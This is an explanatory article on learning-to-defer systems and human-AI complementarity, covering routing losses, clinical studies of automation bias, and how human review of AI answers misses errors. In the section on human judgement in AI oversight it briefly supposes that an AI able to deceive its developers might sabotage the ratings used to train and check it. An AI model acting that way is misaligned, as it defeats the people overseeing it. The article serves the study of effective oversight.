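# Learning to Complement Humans and the AI Errors That Human Oversight Misses

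## Deferral, review and the errors each leaves behind

Learning to defer is a way of building AI systems that answer some cases themselves and pass the others to a person. It is meant for work that people and machines can both do, though not equally well on every case. In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) built such a system to read slides of lymph-node tissue from women with a history of breast cancer and detect whether the disease had spread. For each slide, the system either gives a diagnosis or consults a pathologist, which incurs a penalty. They aimed to focus the machine's learning on cases that people find difficult, and to bring in people where the machine is weak.

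Such a system will still misdiagnose some slides. If pathologists tend to misread the same slides, a pathologist who reviews its diagnoses may not notice the errors. Giving the AI the cases people find hard therefore raises the question of who will catch its mistakes, as well as how accurate the system is.

The router is the rule or model that decides who answers a case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, call it a "rejector" and train it alongside the classifier that answers cases. The AI answers kept cases itself, and deferred cases go to a person. Human-hard cases are those that the people concerned often get wrong when working unaided. Kept cases need not be human-hard, because a router can ignore what people find hard. For example, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built a fact-checker at Google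 DeepMind that rates whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models are accurate. Its router applies a threshold to the AI's confidence and uses no measure of human difficulty. They measure confidence by running the model 50 times and counting how often the valid runs agree. Of 1,918 sentences, the router deferred the 280 that fell at or below the chosen threshold.

Ground truth is the correct answer, or the best available substitute for it. For the lymph-node slides, the substitute is the diagnosis of an expert pathologist with unlimited time, while the "human" answers come from a panel working under realistic time pressure. Human error here means disagreeing with the expert, so a mistake that the expert also makes is not counted.

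### Three jobs for a person

People can do three jobs in these systems: answer the deferred cases, review an AI's answers and accept or reject them, or supply the labels and ratings from which a model learns. Discussions of keeping "a human in the loop" often fail to distinguish these jobs, although they have different requirements.

An answerer works from the case alone and is judged by accuracy. A reviewer sees both the case and the AI's answer, and is judged mainly by catch rate, the probability of flagging an AI answer given that it is wrong. False alarms also matter, because a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect catch rate but is useless. A missed error is a wrong AI answer that passes review or that nobody reviews. In a pure deferral system, nobody reviews the cases the AI keeps, partly to save people's time, so every error among them is missed. A labeller works before either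 the answerer or the reviewer, and a labeller's mistake affects more than one case because it enters the standard by which the model is trained or scored.

One person can do several of these jobs at once, which helps explain the confusion. In the Google DeepMind study, people answer the cases that the AI fact-checker defers. They are also reviewers, because each case is a sentence that another AI wrote. If a developer then trains a model on their ratings, they are also labellers.

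People who can diagnose a case correctly on their own can still miss an AI's error when they review the same case. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists read 115 slides of throat biopsies twice, once unaided and once with an AI's diagnosis on screen, at least two weeks apart. The AI helped overall, raising the share of invasive cancers they found from 83% to 89%. But in 19 assisted readings, the AI and the pathologist both missed a cancer. These readings involved only six slides, and the screen showed that the AI's confidence was low on all six. On four of them, pathologists had found the cancer when they worked alone. The numbers are small, but this is a clear example of people missing an AI's errors on cases they could diagnose themselves.

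The effects are larger when researchers look only at the AI's mistakes. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020) asked 11 pathologists to distinguish two kinds of liver cancer. Compared with working unaided, their odds of a correct diagnosis rose about fourfold when the AI was right and fell to about a quarter when it was wrong. Average accuracy across the group barely changed, so the average did not show either effect. Experience gives some protection. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The simulated AI was wrong on 12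 of 40 mammograms after making no errors at the start, so these figures show how people respond to advice they have learned to trust and do not apply directly to a working clinic.

Human review can fail through automation bias or anchoring. Automation bias is the habit of accepting an automated answer instead of looking for evidence oneself, which leads people to act on wrong advice or overlook what the system failed to flag. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number or judgement one has already seen. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found both when 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and later with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of cases, experts abandoned a correct estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. The AI's estimate influenced the final one nearly as much as the expert's own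 earlier estimate did. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when doing so took extra work.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalysed seven clinical studies in which clinicians committed to a diagnosis, saw an AI's, then made a final decision. In the largest, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of bowel growths. The AI was wrong in 2,865 readings. In 540 of those, the endoscopist was right at first but wrong after seeing the AI's answer. In another 245, the endoscopist corrected an initial error even though the AI was also wrong, perhaps because a second look helped.

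### How two imperfect judges can beat the better one

Complementarity is the condition in which person and AI together do better than either would alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) sets it out in terms of losses, that is, measures of error against the ground truth. With L_H for the person, L_AI for the machine and L_HAI for the team, complementarity holds when

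L_HAI < min(L_H, L_AI).

A team that improves on the person but not on the AI does not qualify.

This is possible because the two make different mistakes. In the endoscopy study, the endoscopists alone were wrong in 23% of readings and the AI in 27%, but both were wrong in only 13%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have brought the error rate down to 13%. The actual final decisions were wrong in 20%, a lower rate than either had alone and about a third of the possible improvement over the endoscopists.

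When a person can overrule the AI, the correction opportunity is the share of cases on which the AI is wrong and the person would be right, here 14%. The overruling risk is the share on which the AI is right and the person would be wrong, here 10%. How much of this possible gain or harm occurs depends on how the team settles its disagreements. Campagner and colleagues prove that if the final decision always keeps an answer on which person and AI agree, the team beats both members exactly when each is wrong more often than right in the cases where they disagree and the decision follows the other.

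Only three of the paper's seven studies reached complementarity. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians who kept their own answer when the AI disagreed were wrong more often than right. The paper calls this a "dominance trap" and suggests that a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. The counts from those four studies fit another explanation at least as well, which is that the stronger the AI is, the more people need to know about when to overrule it. In all four, clinicians made far more errors by rejecting correct AI answers than by accepting wrong ones. In the study of knee scans, the counts were 238 and 21 readings.

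A deferral system moves that decision from the person to the router. The router cannot determine who is right either, so it relies on signs such as the AI's confidence. Developers can also train the model itself to do better where the people it works with are weak, instead of training it to minimise its average error. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) analyses this approach.

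### Human judgement in the oversight of AI

The same ideas have entered AI safety because of a problem with human ratings. Developers train chatbots and similar systems partly on these ratings, making well-rated outputs more likely. If the raters cannot tell a good answer from one that only looks good, training rewards answers for looking good. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks where they may outperform their supervisors. Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean coping with a large number of outputs. They distinguish two ways of using AI in oversight. One divides the rating work between AI raters and people, which is deferral. The other gives human raters an AI assistant that finds evidence or points out flaws, which is assisted review.

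AI raters are already more accurate than people on some tasks, but there are still reasons to keep people involved. An AI's ability is uneven, so a rater that is better than people on average can be worse on a subset of cases that developers can identify. People are also the source of information about what people want, and their wishes change. And an AI capable of deceiving its developers might sabotage the ratings, so its own judgement cannot be the only check on it. Human judgement is therefore needed in training, directly or through the labels that train an AI rater; in evaluation, to check that the rater is good; and in monitoring once a system is in use. Even an AI capable enough to predict what a panel of people would decide could not replace the panel until someone had checked that its predictions were right.

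Whether a person in one of these positions achieves anything is a further matter. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and set four conditions for an effective overseer:

- Causal power: the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that does not work fails this test.
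- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation to see that something is going wrong and what would help.
- Self-control: the overseer can choose a course of action and carry it through, which a job too dull to hold anyone's attention may prevent.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, and has no competing duty that pulls the other way.

All four are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. A pathologist reviewing the slides a deferral system keeps could have full authority to overturn a diagnosis, ample time and good intentions, and still lack epistemic access to the AI's errors. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that developers often build a system to overcome the failings of human experts and then appoint those same experts to oversee it. Reliability can make oversight worse, because people reasonably turn their attention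 elsewhere when a system is nearly always right, and they learn to be careless if nothing bad follows for a while. The remedies the paper discusses include training overseers on real system errors and having them form a view before they see the AI's output.

### Two opposed expectations

One expectation is that complementary errors make oversight stronger, because a person and an AI that fail on different cases each have a fair chance of catching flaws the other misses. Jain and colleagues suggest that a mixed team might also be harder to game, since a model that learns to exploit the weak spots of human raters would still face the AI rater, and one that learns to exploit the AI rater would still face the humans. A reviewer also doesn't always need to be able to solve a case to find the mistake in it. A fact-checker who could not have found the right source can still open the one the AI cites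 and see that it does not support the claim.

One could also expect the opposite, that the same division hides the AI's errors from reviewers. People would notice errors on cases they find easy, but a good division removes many of those errors by sending such cases to people. The errors left among the cases the AI keeps are then increasingly on cases where people are weak. The clinical counts give this some support. In the four studies without complementarity, when the AI was wrong, clinicians who had been right alone ended up right in 86% of readings, while those who had been wrong alone ended up right in 9 of 1,082. Part of this gap arises because the analysis treats every diagnosis as a choice between two options. If the clinician and the AI were both wrong, they had chosen the same answer, so the clinician had little reason to reconsider. The gap was narrower in the endoscopy study, at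 64% against 18%, and in a small study of spinal X-rays, clinicians ended up right in 10 of the 14 readings where both they and the AI had been wrong alone.

Both expectations can hold at once, because the number of missed errors depends on both how many errors the AI makes and what share reviewers catch. The endoscopy rates can serve as an illustration. If an AI makes 100 errors and reviewers catch 64% of them, 36 get through. If a better division of cases halves the errors to 50, but reviewers catch only 18% of those, 41 get through. If it cuts the errors to 40, 33 get through, which is fewer than the original 36.

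## How training to complement a person moves a model's errors

How many errors reviewers miss depends first on which cases the model gets wrong, and training can change which cases those are. Developers usually train a classifier to make as few mistakes as possible over all cases, including those a person will end up answering. Learning to defer instead minimizes the total mistakes made by the model and the person.

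### The loss

Let x be a case, y its ground truth, h(x) the model's answer and m the person's answer. The router r(x) is 0 when the AI keeps the case and 1 when it defers. Mozannar and Sontag define the error of the whole system as

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ].

E is the average over cases, and 1{...} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. The model's mistakes count only on cases the system keeps, and the person's only on cases it defers to them, so the model could be wrong about every deferred case without penalty. Developers can add a penalty for each time the system consults the person.

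The best possible solution has a simple form. The model gives the most probable label, and the router defers when the person is at least as likely to be right as that label:

defer when max P(y | x) ≤ P(m = y | x).

The ideal model is the same whether or not a person is available, because the most probable label for each case doesn't change. Knowledge about the person changes only the router. Complementary training can therefore move a model's errors only when the model falls short of this ideal, either because it is too simple to fit every case or because it has too little training data.

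Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with an artificial problem. The data fall into two groups, and the expert classifies the larger one perfectly. The model can only draw a straight boundary between the two labels, which works for the smaller group but not for the larger. Ordinary training minimizes errors over all the data and is likely to produce a line that fits neither group well. A better system fits the line to the smaller group only and sends the larger group to the expert.

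### Deferral as an extra class

No one can train a network on L directly. A count of mistakes changes in jumps, while training works by small adjustments that follow a slope. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a surrogate, a smooth loss that stands in for the real one. They treat deferral as one more possible answer, so a network for K labels has K + 1 outputs, which it converts into probabilities that sum to one. If p_y is the probability on the true label and p_defer the probability on deferral, the loss for one example is

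−log p_y − 1{m = y} · log p_defer.

When the person is wrong, the second term disappears and the network learns the true label as usual. When the person is right, the two terms conflict because raising one probability leaves less for the other.

The surrogate is consistent, which means a network flexible enough to minimise it exactly would make the same decisions as the optimal rule. Suppose the most likely label for some kind of case has probability 0.7 and the person is right with probability 0.9. At the minimum, the label's output is 0.7/1.9, or about 0.37, and the deferral output is 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47, so the system defers.

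To make the model adapt more strongly to the person, Mozannar and Sontag add a weight, alpha:

−(α · 1{m = y} + 1{m ≠ y}) · log p_y − 1{m = y} · log p_defer.

Setting alpha to 1 gives the original loss. A smaller alpha weakens the pull towards the true label on examples the person gets right, and an alpha of 0 removes it. The model then uses its limited capacity for examples the person gets wrong.

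On 200 randomly generated versions of the two-group problem, the system with alpha at 0 was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than a staged alternative that trained the model on its own. It also matched a system that was given each point's group. With alpha at 0.5 or 1, it did no better than the staged alternative, because training still pushed the model to fit both groups.

Alpha affects who answers as well as what the model learns. When alpha is low, the surrogate is no longer consistent, and the system can defer to a person who is less accurate than the model. Suppose that, on some cases, the model would be right 95% of the time and the person 80%, whatever the true label. The system keeps these cases when alpha is 1. When alpha is 0.5, the weight on the most likely label falls to 0.95 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2) = 0.57, which is below the 0.8 on deferral, so the system hands the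 cases to the person.

### Experiments with images and tweets

Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on standard collections of small images, using the published labels as ground truth. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they simulated an expert who is perfect on some classes and guesses on the rest. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, the simulated expert is right 94% of the time on the classes it knows. A third test used real human answers from CIFAR-10H, for which crowdworkers labelled each of 10,000 images about fifty times. Mozannar and Sontag drew one of those answers at random to stand for the person.

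They compared their system with a staged one, which trains a classifier and then a second model to predict whether the expert will be right. The staged system gives a case to the expert if the second model's confidence is higher than the classifier's, and otherwise leaves it to the classifier. Coverage is the share of cases the AI keeps. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Training | System accuracy | Coverage | Accuracy on kept cases | Accuracy on deferred cases |
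|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, expert knows 5 of 10 classes | Joint, α = 1 | 93.4 | 71.4 | 95.4 | 88.8 |
| | Staged | 92.5 | 72.1 | 92.5 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-100, expert knows 50 of 100 classes | Joint, α = 1 | 83.8 | 74.5 | 86.4 | 76.1 |
| | Staged | 81.9 | 86.7 | 84.6 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10H, human answers | Joint, α = 1 | 96.3 | 51.7 | 99.2 | 93.2 |
| | Staged | 95.1 | 79.5 | 96.1 | 90.9 |

The joint system was more accurate in all three tests, but the two systems' accuracies on the cases they kept are hard to compare. A system that keeps fewer cases can keep the easier ones, which raises its accuracy on them even if the model has not changed. On CIFAR-10H, the joint system kept about half the images and the staged one about four fifths, so the 99.2% and 96.1% accuracies are for different sets of images. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) makes the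 related point that training one method under different coverage limits gives different trade-offs between accuracy and coverage, so a single best result is a poor basis for comparison.

In the CIFAR-10 comparison, coverage was nearly equal, but the joint system made fewer errors on the cases it kept, and the expert made more errors on the cases it deferred. Even this does not prove that training moved the model's errors, because the system may just have been better at choosing which cases to keep. To tell, we would need the model's accuracy on the deferred cases, which the comparison does not include.

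The same problem affects the results with little training data. With 2,000 images, the joint system reached 70.1% and the staged one 62.3%. But the joint system handled only 36% of the cases itself, compared with 73% for the staged one, so much of the gain came from sending more cases to the expert.

The human answers in CIFAR-10H also show that some images are hard for both people and machines. The crowdworkers were right 95.2% of the time overall, but only 93.2% on the images the joint system gave them.

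A system can also make fewer errors overall but spread them less evenly across groups. In another test, Mozannar and Sontag used 24,783 tweets that annotators had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. They simulated an expert who is equally reliable on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The classifier alone was 88.3% accurate, and its rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets was 23 percentage points higher for African-American English. The expert's own gap was only 3 points. Combining the two in the joint system raised accuracy to 93.4% but widened the gap to 29 points. The staged system was about as accurate, at 93.2%, but its gap was 45 points.

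### A loss that weights cases by who will answer them

Wilder and colleagues use no fixed weight like alpha. In their method, the system's own tendency to ask the person determines how much each example matters to the model. It works in four steps:

1. The model produces p(x), a probability for each label.
2. A second function produces q(x), a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the system leans towards asking the person. In training it can take any value in between, so that small changes to it have small effects.
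3. The method blends the two answers in proportion to q and scores the blend against the ground truth, adding the cost c of asking: ℓ(y, q(x) · m + (1 − q(x)) · p(x)) + c · q(x). Here ℓ is a standard loss, and m puts all its probability on the label the person gave.
4. Training adjusts p and q together to reduce this total.

In Learning to Complement Humans, an early version of the training method averaged the person's and the model's losses instead of their answers, but training was often unstable. After training, the system must decide whether or not to ask the person. It asks when (1 − q(x)) · max p(x) < q(x), so it can ask either because it leans strongly towards the person (a high q(x)) or because the model is unsure (a low max p(x)).

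This steers the model by changing the slope of the loss. The log loss, for example, is minus the logarithm of the probability on the true label. If the model works alone and puts 0.5 on that label, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's probability has size 1/0.5 = 2. If the person is right and q is 0.9, the blend already puts 0.95 on the true label, and the slope shrinks to 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11. Improving the model on this example would hardly reduce the loss, so training does little to improve it there. If q is 0.1 instead, the slope is about 1.64, close to the 2 it has when the model works alone.

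If the person is wrong, the factor 1 − q cancels out and the slope is 2 for any q, so the discount applies only to examples the person gets right. Across many similar cases, q rises where people are usually right and falls where they are usually wrong, because relying on a wrong answer is penalized. As a result, the model learns mainly from cases on which the system will not consult a person.

Wilder and colleagues also built a version based on the value of information. It uses three networks: one predicts the true label from the case, one predicts the person's answer from the case, and one predicts the true label from the case and the person's answer together. The system compares the expected result of answering immediately with the expected result of asking the person first, minus a penalty for asking. Staged training fits each network to its own target, while joint training fits all three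 to the team's loss. The system uses the person's answer as evidence, so its final answer can differ from the person's.

### Galaxies and lymph nodes

The first of the two experiments in *Learning to Complement Humans* used Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers sort images of galaxies into five classes. One volunteer's label served as the person's answer, and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers served as the ground truth. The models were trained on 10,000 images and tested on 4,000. Joint training reduced the total loss, which combines errors with a penalty for asking the person, by an average of 39% for the simplest value-of-information model and about 9% for two-layer models.

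Joint training also changed where the model failed. The system referred images to people less often for the most common class, which was easy for the model, and more often for classes that were hard for it. On one of the rarer classes, the jointly trained model did worse than the staged one when working alone, but better with human help. The system referred images from that class only slightly more often, too little to explain the improvement. Joint training had let the model get worse on images that people would help with.

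The clearest evidence comes from the lymph-node slides, which are from a public collection called CAMELYON16. Only 127 slides had both answers from the panel of pathologists and the expert diagnosis used as ground truth. An image network first estimated how likely each patch of a slide was to contain cancer. The models then used summary features of the resulting map, such as the size of the largest suspicious region.

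Wilder and colleagues fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits on those features, to find where the pathologists went wrong. Using only two features, it isolated a region with 10% of the cases and over 68% of the human errors. In that region, the staged model had an error rate of 0.29 and the jointly trained model made no errors. The jointly trained model's error rate rose in another region, where the pathologists were almost perfect.

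This training moved the model's own errors away from slides that pathologists often misread and towards slides they handle well. The loss is designed to do this, since it discounts only the examples people get right. If a pathologist checked every answer the model gave, more of its errors would be ones the pathologist has the skill to notice. In practice, the errors a reviewer would see also depend on which cases the router sends to a person instead of the model. The method also needs correct labels for cases that people get wrong, and here those labels came from the expert's diagnoses.

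The result rests on about 13 slides, a tenth of the 127, so the fall from 0.29 to zero amounts to roughly four errors. The total loss fell by only 2%. With so small a sample, some of the differences between joint and staged value-of-information models were not statistically significant. The effect is supported by more than these numbers, since the mathematics predicts it and the galaxy data show a similar trade-off on a much larger sample. Its size in medical practice is still unknown.

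Two variations on the lymph-node experiment show when joint training helps most. With 50 units in the hidden layer, joint and staged training tied for the simpler kind of system, which has no value-of-information step. With 20 units, joint training reduced the loss by up to 15%. It also helped more when a missed cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm, reducing the loss by up to 10% where the two methods had tied before. Which errors the model avoids matters more in both cases, because a small network cannot avoid them all and weighting missed cancers more heavily makes some errors worse than others.

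### Why the gain shrinks as models grow

Charusaie and colleagues turned this pattern into a theorem. Staged training finds the model with the fewest errors overall and then the best router for it, while joint training looks for the best pair. Let Δ be the extra error of the staged system. For problems with two labels, they prove that

1/(d(H) + 1) ≤ Δ ≤ d(R)/d(H).

Here d(H) is the VC dimension of the family of models that training can choose from, and d(R) is the VC dimension of the family of routers. The VC dimension measures how rich a family is by the largest number of cases it can label in every possible way. If d(H) is 1,000 and d(R) is 10, Δ is between about 0.1 and 1 percentage point. If d(H) is only 9, Δ is at least 10 percentage points.

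The gap shrinks because a rich model can fit both the cases that people will answer and the others. Joint training gains by sacrificing accuracy on the former to improve on the latter, and a rich model doesn't need that trade-off. Specialising also helps only if the router can tell the two kinds of case apart. A simple router can divide them only crudely, which limits the possible gain.

Δ describes the worst possible data and expert, combined with the most favourable families of models and routers for a given richness. On typical data the gap may be much smaller than the lower bound, and the gap for a badly chosen family may exceed the upper bound. Charusaie and colleagues therefore also tested the trend on CIFAR-10, with an expert who is perfect on five classes and guesses on the others. The advantage of joint training fell as they enlarged the classifier while keeping the router's complexity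 fixed. The experiments by Wilder and colleagues fit this trend.

The theorem concerns total error, but the reasoning also applies to where the errors occur. If a model can fit both the cases that are hard for humans and the easy ones, complementary training gains little by giving up accuracy on one group to improve it on the other, and the helpful shift seen in the lymph-node data should shrink. Many of the remaining errors will come from information missing from the case, which reweighting the examples cannot supply.

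A large model may still need to defer to a person who has information it lacks, such as a radiologist who has the patient's records when the AI has only the X-ray. Mozannar and Sontag imitated this gap by hiding the left side of every chest X-ray from the model while keeping a simulated radiologist's accuracy the same. All the methods did worse, but joint training kept its lead over the staged alternatives. That lead could come from better choices about which X-rays to hand over, even if the model's own errors had not moved.

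### When human answers are scarce

Joint training also requires the person's answers, which few datasets record for every example. Staged training can learn the task from all the labelled data and use the smaller set with human answers only to fit the router. Charusaie and colleagues found that staged training outperformed joint training on CIFAR-10 when only a small part of the data had expert answers. Pretraining the joint system on the full data narrowed the difference but did not remove it.

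One remedy is to predict the missing answers. For CIFAR-10H, Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for only 5,000 of the images they trained on. They trained a model on those 5,000 to predict whether a person would be wrong, then applied it to 50,000 images without human answers. The joint results in the table come from this method. The method works because the surrogate depends only on whether the person was right, not on which label they chose.

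Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, address the same problem when there are several experts. Standard methods require every expert to label the whole training set, which is slow and expensive. Their method uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the experts' missing answers and refitting the system to those estimates. It performed about as well as earlier methods or better. Another 2025 paper, *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, still lists training without expert predictions as future work.

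A developer can also choose which human answers to collect. Charusaie and colleagues propose keeping a set of candidate predictors of the person's errors and asking the person only about cases where the candidates disagree. If one candidate describes the person's errors exactly, the number of answers needed grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the error the developer will tolerate. With randomly chosen cases, their bound grows roughly with 1/ε². A candidate is unlikely to describe a real person's errors exactly, so the saving in practice would probably be smaller.

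### Deferral with newer methods and large models

Recent work on surrogates has moved away from changing what the model learns. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that the extra-class approach can damage the classifier when there are many experts. Each correct expert adds a term that competes with the true label, even if that expert knows nothing the others do not. On CIFAR-10 with 32 simulated experts whose knowledge overlapped, a system trained with Mozannar and Sontag's loss was 71.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% for a classifier alone.

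The replacement loss separates the two tasks. One part trains the classifier on the true labels as usual. The other trains a separate estimate of each expert's probability of being right. The router then compares the classifier's top probability with the highest of these estimates. In the same test, this system reached 91.9%.

The classifier's part of the new loss does not depend on the experts, so a case that every expert gets right gives the classifier's outputs the same training signal as one that every expert gets wrong. This removes the mechanism that moved errors in the lymph-node experiment, except for any effect through layers that the two tasks share.

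Montreuil and colleagues measured the effect of those shared layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. With separate networks for the two tasks, joint and staged training differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. The two procedures minimise the same loss in that case, so the result doesn't independently test the theorem. Sharing layers raised system accuracy by 0.3 to 0.5 points. It also made the classifier more accurate when it classified every image itself, so the gain seems to come from better learning overall rather than specialisation.

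The choice of router had a much larger effect. An earlier staged method with the same classifier scored 4 to 5 points lower than the new staged one.

Developers often have to treat a large language model as fixed. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) points out that a model's makers may have trained it on private data and released only the finished model. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) recommends a staged method because it can add the option of abstaining to a large model without retraining it.

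Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, consider it impractical to adapt a large model to a particular person when users can access it only through a company's interface. They suggest instead choosing people who do well on questions that are hard for the model. Their system defers to a human expert when a model's written reasoning is unusually long, which is a sign of difficulty. On 500 of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, deferring 7.5% of the questions cut Qwen3's error rate on the rest from about 3% to 1%. The same signal did not help with OpenAI's o3. The study assumes that the expert answers every question correctly, so these figures leave out human mistakes.

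In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) also fitted routers to finished models. On average, the routers did almost no better than the AI alone or the human raters alone, whichever was better.

This work is consistent with the theorem's prediction that training a rich model around a person brings little benefit, but it does not test it. Developers use staged methods with large models mostly because retraining is expensive or impossible, not because they compared the two approaches and found no difference. For oversight, this means that a large model's errors usually stay where its ordinary training left them, and the router assigns those cases to the model or the person.

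One exception is *ComplLLM* (2026), which fine-tunes a language model to find information in text that decision-makers have not yet used. The measure of success is what the model adds to existing judgements, so this is complementary training of a large model. But the model only points out and explains the overlooked information, and a person still makes the decision.

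## Which errors remain after cases are divided between person and AI

A router assigns each case to the person or the AI, so it changes which errors remain even when the model stays the same. Under the optimal rule from Mozannar and Sontag, the AI handles a case when its expected error is lower than the person's. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proved that this rule gives the best router for any fixed model, so the rule also applies to large models that developers cannot retrain.

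The person's expected error is the average error of the people who might answer. Okati and colleagues show that scoring the average of their answers instead gives the wrong figure. If two doctors grade a disease as 2 and 4 and the true grade is 3, their average is correct, but whichever doctor gets the case will be off by one.

### Why re-solving kept cases does harm

The errors of person and AI each divide into the ones they share and the ones only that party makes:

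AI's error rate = both wrong + correction opportunity

person's error rate = both wrong + overruling risk

On kept cases the AI's error rate is the lower of the two. The share on which both are wrong appears in both lines, so subtracting it leaves

correction opportunity < overruling risk.

This holds for each kind of case the AI keeps, and so for all of them together.

A reviewer who solves every kept case again and overrules the AI whenever the two answers differ replaces the AI's answers with their own. If the reviewer is only as accurate as the people in the router's comparison, this does net harm. For example, suppose the AI is wrong on 10% of 200 kept cases and people are wrong on 40%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of cases, only the AI is wrong on 6% (the opportunity), and only the person is wrong on 36% (the risk). The reviewer corrects 12 answers and spoils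 72, so the number of errors rises from 20 to 80.

The size of the harm does not depend on independence. Shi and colleagues write both quantities with the covariance C of the two parties' errors, which is positive when person and AI fail together more often than chance would produce:

opportunity = (person's accuracy × AI's error rate) − C

risk = (AI's accuracy × person's error rate) − C

More overlap lowers the opportunity and the risk by the same amount. In the example, the opportunity can range from 0 to 10%, and the risk is always 30 percentage points higher.

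The result does not rule out a benefit from a specialist reviewer who is better than the AI on the cases the AI keeps, such as the expert whose diagnoses served as ground truth for the lymph-node slides. An ordinary reviewer might also help by overruling the AI on some disagreements and letting others stand, provided the reviewer chooses them well.

### When asking has a price

If the system pays a cost c each time it asks the person, the AI keeps a case when its error rate is below the person's plus c, and the result loosens to

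correction opportunity < overruling risk + c.

The AI will now keep some cases that a person would answer better. With c at 5 percentage points, it keeps cases on which it is wrong 8% of the time and people are wrong 5% of the time. Having people re-solve 1,000 of these cases would remove a net 30 errors, fewer than the 50 the developer requires to justify 1,000 consultations. Human review could still be worthwhile if checking an answer takes much less time than producing one.

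A fixed limit on people's workload has the same effect. Okati and colleagues show that the best router then defers the cases where the AI's error exceeds the person's by the most, until it reaches the limit. The fewer cases people can take, the larger that difference must be before the router defers a case. A hospital with few pathologists would therefore have its AI keep many slides that pathologists read well. A pathologist checking the AI's work would have a good chance of noticing errors on those slides.

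### Missed errors in number and in share

An invented example can separate the effects of routing, training and review. Of 1,000 cases, 800 are easy for people and 200 are hard. People get 2% of the easy cases and 40% of the hard ones wrong. An ordinary AI gets 5% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones wrong. A complementary AI, trained to do better where people are weak, gets 12% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones wrong. Reviewers catch 90% of AI errors on easy cases and 30% on hard ones.

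For either AI, the optimal rule sends the easy cases to people and the hard ones to the AI. The table compares this rule with having the AI answer every case. In all four arrangements, people review every answer the AI gives, but nobody reviews the answers people give. The last column assumes that reviewers correct every error they catch and never change a correct answer to a wrong one.

| Arrangement | AI errors | Catch rate | Missed AI errors | People's errors | All remaining errors |
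|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI answers everything | 80 | 60% | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Ordinary AI with routing | 40 | 30% | 28 | 16 | 44 |
| Complementary AI answers everything | 116 | 80% | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Complementary AI with routing | 20 | 30% | 14 | 16 | 30 |

Between the first and last rows, the catch rate halves, but missed AI errors fall from 32 to 14. Routing alone causes the whole drop in the catch rate, because it removes the easy cases, where reviewers catch nearly every error. Since reviewers missed few errors on those cases, routing reduces missed errors by only 4. Training the AI to do better on the hard cases reduces them by another 14.

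The number of undetected AI errors fell from 32 to 14, which is the relevant measure for someone concerned with the harm they do. But the share of answers that were wrong among those that passed review rose from 3.4% (32 of 952) to 7.2% (14 of 194), which matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer. The number of errors reviewers caught fell from 48 to 6, so a developer who judged progress by that number would think the AI's undetected errors were much rarer than they are.

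Deferral helps less once people review the AI's answers, as the last column shows. The complementary AI with routing then leaves 30 errors, barely fewer than the 32 left by the ordinary AI with review, and adding a router to the ordinary AI increases its errors. The optimal rule assumes that nobody will check the answers the AI keeps. It does well under that assumption, since without review the complementary AI with routing would leave 36 errors, against 80 for the ordinary AI alone and 96 for people alone. When reviewers are available, the rule should instead compare the person's error rate with the rate that remains after review. On the easy cases, the ordinary AI with a reviewer leaves errors in 0.5% of cases, while a person answering alone leaves them in 2%.

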